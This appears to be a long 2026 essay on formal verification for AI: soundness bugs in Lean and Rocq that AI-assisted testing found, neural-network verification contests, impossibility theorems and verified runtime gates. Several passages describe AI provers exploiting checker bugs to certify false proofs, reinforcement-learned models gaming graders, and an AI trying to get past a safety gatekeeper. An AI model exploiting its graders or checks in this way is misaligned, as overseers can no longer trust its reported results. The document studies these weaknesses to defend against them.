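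*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a fault that mattered mostly to people who train or grade provers. Before version 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?` could report success, without the usual warning about placeholders, although no theorem had passed the kernel. A grader that checked only for errors would have counted this as a proof. The damage is worse in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. The paper recommends using the strictest available checks in that setting.

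### What the logic has to guarantee

Even with a clean listing, the buyer relies on Lean's logic. For safety theorems they rely on it for less than one might think, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, given input *x*, breaks the safety rule at step *s*. The program is safe if this never happens:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(P) \;=\; \forall x\, \forall s,\;\, \neg\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

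Suppose the logic proves Safe(*P*), but some input *x*₀ makes the program break the rule at step *s*₀. Running the program for *s*₀ steps would confirm the violation. The logic can reproduce that finite calculation, so it also proves Viol(*P*, *x*₀, *s*₀), which contradicts Safe(*P*). Therefore, if the logic is consistent, any safety theorem it proves is true. A theorem that the program eventually answers every request has a different form, and trusting it requires the stronger assumption that what the logic proves is true.

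Hardly anyone doubts that Lean's logic is consistent. The trouble in 2026 came from the programs that implement it.

### Faults in the checkers

A *soundness bug* allows a kernel-approved proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. On 22 July 2026, Lean fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

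Three days later Ramana Kumar, the co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*, published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it was wrong even though it contained no placeholder. De Moura explains the bug behind it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In Lean a type can take a parameter that its contents never use. When the kernel translated certain types of this kind into a simpler internal form, it dropped the parameter and so did not check what the prover had put there. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

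The false proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but a week-old version mishandled a different kind of expression. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel didn't check. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda fault a week before the Lean one was found. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

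The August release notes list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July (Lean, 2026). On 14 September, Lean fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models (Lean, 2026). One was in how the kernel records which expressions it has found equal. Its equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It might confirm that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, yet fail on *A* and *C*. The kernel stored all three in one group, so its result for *A* and *C* depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different exploits.

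The table shows how the independent checkers did. Lean4lean is a second checker, written in Lean itself.

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked type parameter (July) | Current version catches it; a week-old version accepted the false proof | Has the same fault |
| Equality answers that depend on order (September) | Catches both exploits | Not reported |
| Missing check when extracting data from a proof (September) | Accepted the false proof | Believed free of it |
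| A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflows (September) | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

Neither alternative would have been enough on its own. Lean4lean had the July fault because its developers copied that part of the official kernel's design.

Rocq had similar problems. Programs in Rocq can serve as proofs, so every function has to terminate. Otherwise one could define a function *f*(*n*) as *f*(*n*) + 1, so that *f*(0) = *f*(0) + 1 and therefore 0 = 1. In 2026 researchers found several ways to get nonterminating functions past Rocq's termination check. VulnCheck, which publishes records of security flaws, credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding one that Rocq fixed in version 9.2.0. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora got its repaired package in October, six weeks after opening a ticket about that flaw. Anyone who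 installs a checker from a distribution should therefore check the version number.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes another Rocq fault that is harder for an auditor to catch, because Rocq's own listing of assumptions reports a proof of `False` as clean. The entry gives no fix. VulnCheck notes that in a related case Rocq's standalone checker does reject the file, so it is worth checking the compiled proof separately. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson.

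Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggests that this many faults were found in one summer because models had become strong enough to find them. The number of faults doesn't mean that proof assistants got worse. All three September faults require input that somebody has deliberately constructed to trigger them, so they are little threat to a mathematician checking their own work.

It is less clear whether provers have started to cheat without being asked to. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects it, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that exploit their graders. He says nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company deliberately looked for all the bugs it reported. Lean's notes attribute the September faults to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests it did. This makes little difference to a buyer, since a false proof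 is useless either way.

### Bugs around verified programs

In the best-known field study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some of these bugs crashed servers, returned wrong results to clients or invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

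A passage quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the *shim*, unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, although they spent over eight months looking there too. Verdi depends on several components outside its proof. Its developers proved the protocol in Coq, translated it automatically into the programming language OCaml, and then added the shim. Slides from the University of Washington, where Verdi was developed, list its trusted base as the shim, Coq, OCaml and the operating system.

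A specification can be too weak. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of one that doesn't guarantee that a request takes effect at most once. If a client asks a bank to pay £50, gets no reply and asks again, the system may pay £100 and still satisfy its theorem.

Fonseca and colleagues contrast the lack of protocol bugs with the many known bugs in unverified distributed systems. Jones (2017), replying to Faria on a system safety mailing list, objected that this is the wrong comparison, and that showing proofs are worthwhile would require spending the same money on other methods, such as heavy testing, and comparing the reliability of the resulting software. As far as I can tell from the reports of the study, it didn't attempt this, so it shows where proofs work but not whether they were the best use of the money.

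Xuejun Yang and colleagues got a similar result in 2011, when they tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that reads the source code, but none in its verified optimisation stages.

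The same 2026 post tests the AI-made conversion of zlib to Lean. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent attack it with malformed files. The agent ran the program 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which has no theorems. That part accepted the size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program request far more memory than the computer had and crash.

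The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every Lean program that uses byte arrays. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23 in a 64-bit number. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. The theorem about compression remains true because it describes Lean's mathematical byte arrays, which never overflow.

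### Remedies and what they cost

For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, checks that it proves the user's statement, and replays it through the official kernel, an outside checker or both. The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code on the user's computer. The user still has to write the statement correctly, and the proof can't use native evaluation, so proofs with long calculations can be much slower.

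*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested such checks by planting errors in proofs about models of games. Lean and an audit of the statements together caught all 12 invalid proofs, all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of a model, and all six theorems that were true only because nothing met their premises. They missed every error in the rules of the game itself, as well as theorems that named the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model.

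A second checker takes little compute to run. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reports that his checker takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one and can handle all of Lean's mathematical library. Writing and maintaining these checkers takes more effort than running them. Lean runs a public arena where anyone can submit a checker, because a disagreement between two checkers means at least one of them has a bug.

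Some proofs have to be checked by machine. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude, that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean checked it and declared "full confidence" the next day. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves. The proof passed, though mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question.

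Another remedy is to make the checker smaller and verify it. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes Milawa, a theorem prover whose core has about 2,000 lines. Myreen and his colleagues proved the core sound down to the machine code, including the roughly 7,000 processor instructions of the Lisp system that runs it. But Milawa's logic is much simpler than Lean's, so people have to do more work to state and prove the same things. Carneiro has verified parts of his Lean checker, but the July fault shows that a partly verified checker can still be wrong in its unverified parts. Even a small kernel may rely on larger libraries. Since September, Lean has required a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to accept false results.

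The buyer can choose a verified compiler such as CompCert, which usually produces somewhat slower programs, or ask for a proof about the compiled program. The proof for the verified xv6 kernel covers the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It depends instead on a formal model of the processor and devices, and takes far more work than a proof about source code.

Reproducible builds help check whether the program in use came from the source code covered by the proof. Two people build the source code on separate machines and compare the results byte by byte. If the results match each other and the installed program, nobody has swapped the program after the build. Developers first have to remove anything that varies between machines, such as dates and folder names. A match doesn't show that the compiler is correct, since both people may have used the same faulty one.

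### A checklist for an outsider

1. **Write the statement first.** Put it in a separate file, with every definition it uses, before reading the supplier's version. If you can't read Lean, pay somebody who can and who doesn't work for the supplier.
2. **Build the proof in a sandbox.** Use a computer you can erase, without passwords, customer data or a network connection.
3. **Compare the statements by program.** Run comparator on your file and the supplier's proof. Two statements that look identical may use different definitions.
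4. **List the axioms.** Accept `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Reject `sorryAx`, and get a written reason for anything else. For a valuable proof, repeat this with a separate tool, because the built-in command is user-interface code that may have bugs of its own, as Rute (2025) warns.
5. **Run at least two independent checkers.** Update them first, and write down the versions. If one crashes or runs out of memory, treat the proof as unchecked.
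6. **Try the premises on a real case.** Ask for an input that meets all of them, with a proof that it does.
7. **Ask what has no proof.** The supplier should list the parsers, network code, libraries and runtime that the program uses. Test these with malformed, oversized and repeated inputs.
8. **Ask what the theorem is about.** It may describe a protocol, source code or a compiled program. For a protocol or source code, ask what connects it to the program you will run.
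9. **Match the installed program.** Rebuild it from the checked source and compare the files, then do so again after every update.
10. **Keep the proof.** When someone reports a fault in a checker, run the stored proof through the repaired version.

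## Proving properties of a neural network

People and AI agents write ordinary programs in parts that each have a purpose, and a proof can follow those parts. A neural network is a program too, but training sets its numbers, and nobody can point to the loop that needs an invariant. One can still state a theorem about it. Let *f* be the function the network computes, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of safe outputs. The task is to prove

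$$\forall x \in X, \quad f(x) \in Y.$$

For an image classifier, *X* might contain every picture that differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and *Y* every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A proof has to cover all of these pictures, including any that an attacker might look for.

### A network with two hidden units

In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and replaces a negative total with 0. Engineers call this a ReLU. Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1:

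$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can have. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does *h*₂. This proves only that *y* is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, so the claim is true, but these interval bounds are too loose to prove it. They allow *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both be 1, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂.

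Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise *h*₁ is 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Write *z* for *x*₁ − *x*₂. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2, so *h*₁ ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. In the same way, *h*₂ ≤ (−*z* + 1)/2. Adding the two makes *z* cancel:

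$$y \;\le\; \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The lines preserve the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which intervals lose. The best current verifiers use lines like these. But a line only approximates the unit, and in a network with many layers the errors build up until the verifier has to split after all.

### Why the cases multiply

A unit is *undecided* if its total is positive for some inputs in *X* and negative for others. Each undecided unit has two cases, so a proof may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations for *n* undecided units. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Usually the number is far smaller, because the totals of many units keep the same sign throughout *X* and most of the remaining combinations can't occur. The network above has two undecided units and so four combinations, but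 one split was enough.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would therefore show that P equals NP, which hardly anyone expects. The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the four conditions on *x* and *y* from Philipp's example, which no assignment satisfies, and write 1 for true and 0 for false. For each condition, one unit outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

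| Condition | Unit |
|---|---|
| *x* or *y* | max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*) |
| *x* or not *y* | max(0, *y* − *x*) |
| not *x* or *y* | max(0, *x* − *y*) |
| not *x* or not *y* | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) |

The network adds up the four units, and the total is 0 when every condition holds. The total is also 0 when *x* and *y* are both one half, so the network needs a second output that detects values between 0 and 1. For example, *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that the two outputs are never 0 together is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

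Puzzles with known answers help expose bugs in verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that included 100 networks made from such puzzles, 50 from puzzles with a solution and 50 from puzzles without one.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The leading tools combine bounds and splitting, a method called *branch and bound*:

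1. Search for a counterexample by changing an input step by step in whatever direction makes the output worse.
2. If the search fails, compute bounds on the output. If everything within the bounds is safe, the proof is complete.
3. If not, split the problem, either by treating an undecided unit as on in one case and off in the other, or by cutting *X* into smaller pieces.
4. Repeat this for each piece until the bounds cover every piece, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

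In July 2026 the competition ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that never splits solved 1,551, only 544 of them with proofs. Counterexamples are apparently easier to find than proofs, and much of the work on splitting and tighter bounds has gone into proofs.

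The networks had between about 100 parameters and 138 million. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of positions and speeds | 100% |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 | The predicted life of a part stays in range, or moves the right way, when sensor readings change | 100% |
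| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network reads about the right distance from the picture | 95% |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the answer | 80% |

On a set of image problems that its designer had selected partly for difficulty, the winner solved 63%.

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. The contestants voted on which sets to include in the main track, and designers often removed problems that a simple method could solve. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) concern tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters. The field is growing, though. The main track had 24 problem sets in 2026, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report for the previous contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

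Those 1,080 problems are also the closest the contest came to a chatbot's behaviour. One of the networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its input is a list of numbers that another model produces from the user's sentence. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers only the numbers in the box, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer for every wording of a sentence. A new wording may fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the model that produces the numbers.

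### Trusting the verifier

These tools don't yet fit the scheme of an untrusted prover and a small checker. Like the solver Z3, they can produce a counterexample when a property fails, but when they report that a property holds, they usually give no proof that people can check. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal. For now, people usually discover a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample.

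The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports that the property holds if all the outputs it has found look safe. On the generated road scenes it was right on 19 of 21 problems, which is respectable for a testing tool, but the two wrong answers left it with a negative score.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the software. This is an impressive use of AI for verification, but it reverses the usual arrangement because an AI wrote the program that gives the verdicts, and no small kernel checked the 1,947 properties the program reported as proved.

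Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step and different processors may round differently. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted against a rival's proof only if the network breaks the rule when the competition organisers run it in one fixed version of the software. Near the boundary of the safe set, the answer can still change on another machine. A careful user would therefore ask for a proof with some margin, such as *y* ≤ 1.49 when the real limit is 1.5.

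### Why frontier models are out of reach

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the contest. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models.

The comparison is worse for *transformers*, the kind of network behind language models. Some of the networks for generated road scenes contain them, but these networks have at most 68 million parameters. The two transformers in the contest's photo-classification problems have at most 76,000, less than a two-millionth of GPT-3. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The two transformers classify about 60% of pictures correctly when choosing among ten kinds of object, and the problems allow each colour value to change by only one step out of 255.

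A proof is hard when the network is large and the range of inputs is wide, so size alone isn't the best measure of difficulty. If *X* contains a single input, anyone can verify even the largest model by running it once. Some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters change just one pixel, which probably leaves most of its units decided. A useful theorem about a chatbot would have to cover every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

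A chatbot produces its answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again, so a property of a 500-token answer concerns 500 linked runs. If the model can search the web or run programs, the theorem also needs a formal description of what those tools might return. Any further training changes the network, so the proof has to be redone unless somebody finds a way to reuse it.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

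Understanding how a neural network works may reduce the large number of cases a verifier would otherwise have to consider. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wrote 102 proof strategies and compared how much computation each needed and how good a guarantee it gave.

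The theorems give a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible lists, so they can hold even if the model makes some mistakes. The longest proof strategy runs the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy. With lists of four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that is 64⁴, or about 16.8 million lists. The shorter strategies use the model's mechanism, which is to give most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore check how much more weight the model gives to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and consider only the worst mixture of smaller numbers for each possible largest one. The work then grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, and some strategies need even less.

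Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. A proof might certify much lower accuracy than the model really has, because it replaced part of the model with a simple pattern and had to allow for the worst possible error. The guarantee improved when the pattern matched the model's real workings more closely. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, can use this to score an explanation, because a wrong explanation won't lead to a short proof that certifies close to the model's real accuracy.

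The part of the network that no simple pattern explains is hard to handle in a proof. Suppose a simplified model leaves an error of up to 0.1 in each of 100 terms. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 1. But a proof can't assume that they cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 10. The next layer then starts from this wider range and adds errors of its own. Gross and colleagues identified such compounding, patternless errors as a key challenge for the method.

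The best-known follow-up work has stayed with small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 pairs to test, and the speedup has little practical use. The proof is interesting for what it reveals about the explanation of how the networks work.

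The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has pursued a different answer to the noise problem since 2022. Its researchers want methods that assume unexplained errors are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Such methods would give an estimate of the model's behaviour instead of a proof, and may suit large networks much better. However, there is no kernel to check such an estimate, and the assumption of independence might fail for a network that someone has trained to misbehave in rare cases.

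### What would one prove?

Suppose a perfect verifier could settle any statement of the form "for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*" in a second. To prove that a chatbot is harmless, its owner would still have to specify *Y*, the set of harmless answers. No such set exists in a form a computer can use, and people don't agree on what it should contain. For example, the same instructions for opening a lock without a key may be harmless when given to a locksmith but harmful when given to a burglar.

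Honesty is even harder to specify, because it depends on whether the speaker believes the answer. If two people say that a shop is open and only one believes it, only that person is honest. Specifying honesty for a network would require a formula for what the network "believes", and researchers have no agreed definition of that.

One way round this is to let a second network judge the answers. The set *Y* is then formally defined as every answer that the judge scores well. The generated road scenes in the competition work this way. One network draws a picture of a car at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the two distances are close. The proof doesn't establish that the picture shows a car at that distance, or a car at all, because a smear would also pass if the second network estimated the right distance from it. Similarly,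 if the judge scored harmlessness, any harmful answer it misclassified would count as safe, so a network proven safe could still give harmful answers.

Formal properties exist where people have already written precise rules. The contest includes networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid. Each generator has limits, each line can carry only so much power, and the power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it. These rules can be written as a formula, so one can ask how badly a network's plan might break them. Similarly, one can state as a formal property that a chatbot with tools never calls the function that deletes files. Such properties are valuable, but a system could satisfy many of them and still lie to its users.

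### Do the impossibility theorems settle the matter?

Some researchers argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle. One result they use is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. If the programming language can express every computation, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a program could run some computation and do harm only if the computation ends. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs are harmless could also tell whether any given computation ends, which Turing proved impossible.

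Rice's theorem has little to do with the stop-sign classifier, because one pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications and so always ends. For networks made of ReLU units, checking every case always gives an answer, though it may take longer than a human lifetime. The theorem is relevant to an AI agent that writes programs and runs them with no limit on time or memory. Even then, it rules out only a procedure that works for every program. People can still prove a particular program safe, as they did for the seL4 kernel.

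*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) states these limits more precisely. It considers an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rule and has unlimited time, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs have no limit on time or memory. If the rule is "never open the safe", every program that breaks it has checkable evidence, because one can run the program until the safe opens. But no checkable set of rules can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. For the rules "never let the published output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", checkable evidence can't exist for all the programs that comply, nor for all those that don't.

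One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that every such number is a sum of two primes (this is Goldbach's conjecture), but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify the program. The statement in his summary that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is a little too strong. He shows that a gatekeeper can approve every program that only loads a number and returns it, though it can't approve every safe program.

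A time limit makes the problem solvable but not easy. Suppose programs may run for at most *T* steps. A program can run the gatekeeper's checker on its own code, open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing otherwise. If the checker finishes well before the limit, it is wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the program is allowed to run. The problem is also solvable for real computers because their memory is finite, but a machine with just 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and an always-correct checker may need a comparable number of steps.

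These troublesome programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed none. This is only mildly reassuring for AI safety, because the program's author may be an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper.

The better reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the ones that people actually need. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

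$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

A verifier can refuse any program it can't prove safe. Linux already does this for small programs that extend the operating system, using the eBPF verifier. Proof-carrying code works the same way. Both reject some safe programs, but few people will need one whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture. If a program is too strange to verify, its author, human or AI, can write a simpler one.

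### A theorem that proves less than its title

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) appears to go further, arguing that even individual decisions cannot be verified if they contain enough information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and a safety policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output obeys the policy". Hasan assumes that the verifier never proves anything false, that a computer can list its proofs one by one, and that *P*(*x*) holds for a substantial fraction of all strings.

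His theorem is that, for large enough *n*, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \;\wedge\; K(x) > n.$$

Suppose the verifier could prove, for *n* equal to a billion, that no program shorter than *n* bits prints a particular string *x*. Then a program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print its *x*. This program has to contain the verifier and the number one billion, which takes only 30 bits to write, so it could easily be far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints *x*, which contradicts the statement the verifier proved.

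Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe decisions above a certain complexity doesn't follow from this. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed proof system cannot prove *K*(*x*) > *n*, the claim that *x* is complex, once *n* is large enough. But a verifier can certify that a decision is safe without proving that it is complex. For example, half of all strings obey the policy "the first bit is 1", including arbitrarily complex ones, and a one-line program correctly certifies every one of them.

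Hasan sensibly recommends that each decision come with its own proof, but his conclusion, if right, would also apply to this remedy. Something has to check those proofs, and he defines a verifier as a fixed checker that accepts or rejects a proof about a given *x*.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can have all three properties in its title, as the paper defines them. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at *human level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

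The proof uses a program *G* that runs the AI system on *G*'s own code to find out whether *G* always stops. If the answer is "yes", *G* runs forever. With any other answer, *G* stops. An accurate system can't answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. So *G* stops, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can never answer "yes". Adding this fact to the system doesn't help, because one can write a new *G* for the improved version. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to other properties of programs, such as never entering a harmful state, as long as running the AI system doesn't itself cause harm.

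People arguably have the same weakness. If a program runs forever whenever Alice declares that it stops, she can't correctly declare that it stops, but Bob can see the answer. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are superior, and they note that their result is about the worst case, so a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The theorem therefore does little to weaken the proposal to verify other systems with AI. The prover needs to be accurate, which the checker ensures, but it doesn't need to solve every problem that a human can. If the prover is given *G*, it stops without an answer, and its users can ask the owners of *G* to write a program that doesn't depend on the prover's output about it.

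### Designing networks that are easy to verify

The valid theorems here are all about verifiers that must handle any program they are given. But engineers can choose what to build, partly for how easy it is to verify. Similarly, bridge engineers build the kinds of bridge whose strength they can calculate, even though nobody can calculate the strength of an arbitrary heap of steel.

This works for networks up to a point, because two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The competition included a tool called Relusplitter that makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. One way to do this is to replace a value *z*, which needs no case split, with

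$$1 + \max(0,\, z-1) - \max(0,\, 1-z).$$

This always equals *z*, but it adds two undecided units if *z* can be on either side of 1. A supplier could do this deliberately to avoid scrutiny, so a buyer who wants a proof should ask for it before accepting the network.

Developers can also make networks easier to verify by rewarding them during training for tight bounds as well as correct answers, but this has considerable drawbacks. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers that recognise ten kinds of object. When an attacker may change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, one such network classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66.0% that the attacker could not change the correct answer. At 8 steps, which most people would hardly notice, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the network for 2 steps was slightly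 more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share with a proof dropped to 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time more often.

The argument that people can design networks to be verifiable is therefore a convincing answer to the impossibility theorems, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a verifiable chatbot. Nobody has trained a network that is both as capable as a frontier model and simple enough for these tools, and someone would still have to state formally what property it should have. If the network itself can't be verified, people can surround it with verified code that checks its actions one at a time, or try to extract a readable program from it.

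## Guarding a neural network with verified code, or replacing it

When nobody can verify a neural network directly, its owners can put a *gate* around it, a small verified program that passes or blocks each action the network proposes. This requires a mathematical description of the network's surroundings. The owners can also replace the network by using it only to discover how to do a task, writing the method down as an ordinary program, and verifying and running that program instead. This is possible only if the network's skill fits into a program that someone can verify.

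### A gate for a driverless van

Suppose a neural network drives a van, and the owners want a guarantee that the van never hits a stationary obstacle. The gate uses the van's speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes start to work, and the deceleration *b* they then produce. The van travels *vt* during the delay and *v*²/2*b* while it slows down, so its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

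At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 5 m/s², this comes to 10 + 40 = 50 m.

Ten times a second, the network proposes an action, and the gate calculates the van's position and speed a tenth of a second later. The gate allows the action if the van could still stop in time from there, and brakes otherwise. With a parked lorry 60 m ahead, continuing at 20 m/s would leave 58 m, which is enough to stop, so the gate allows it. At 51 m, the same action would leave 49 m, which is too little, so the gate brakes and the van stops 1 m short of the lorry.

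The proof is a short induction. If the van can stop in time now, then either it takes an action after which it can still stop in time, or it brakes now and stops. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the theorem would still hold if the network had a trillion parameters or if an attacker had trained it to aim for lorries.

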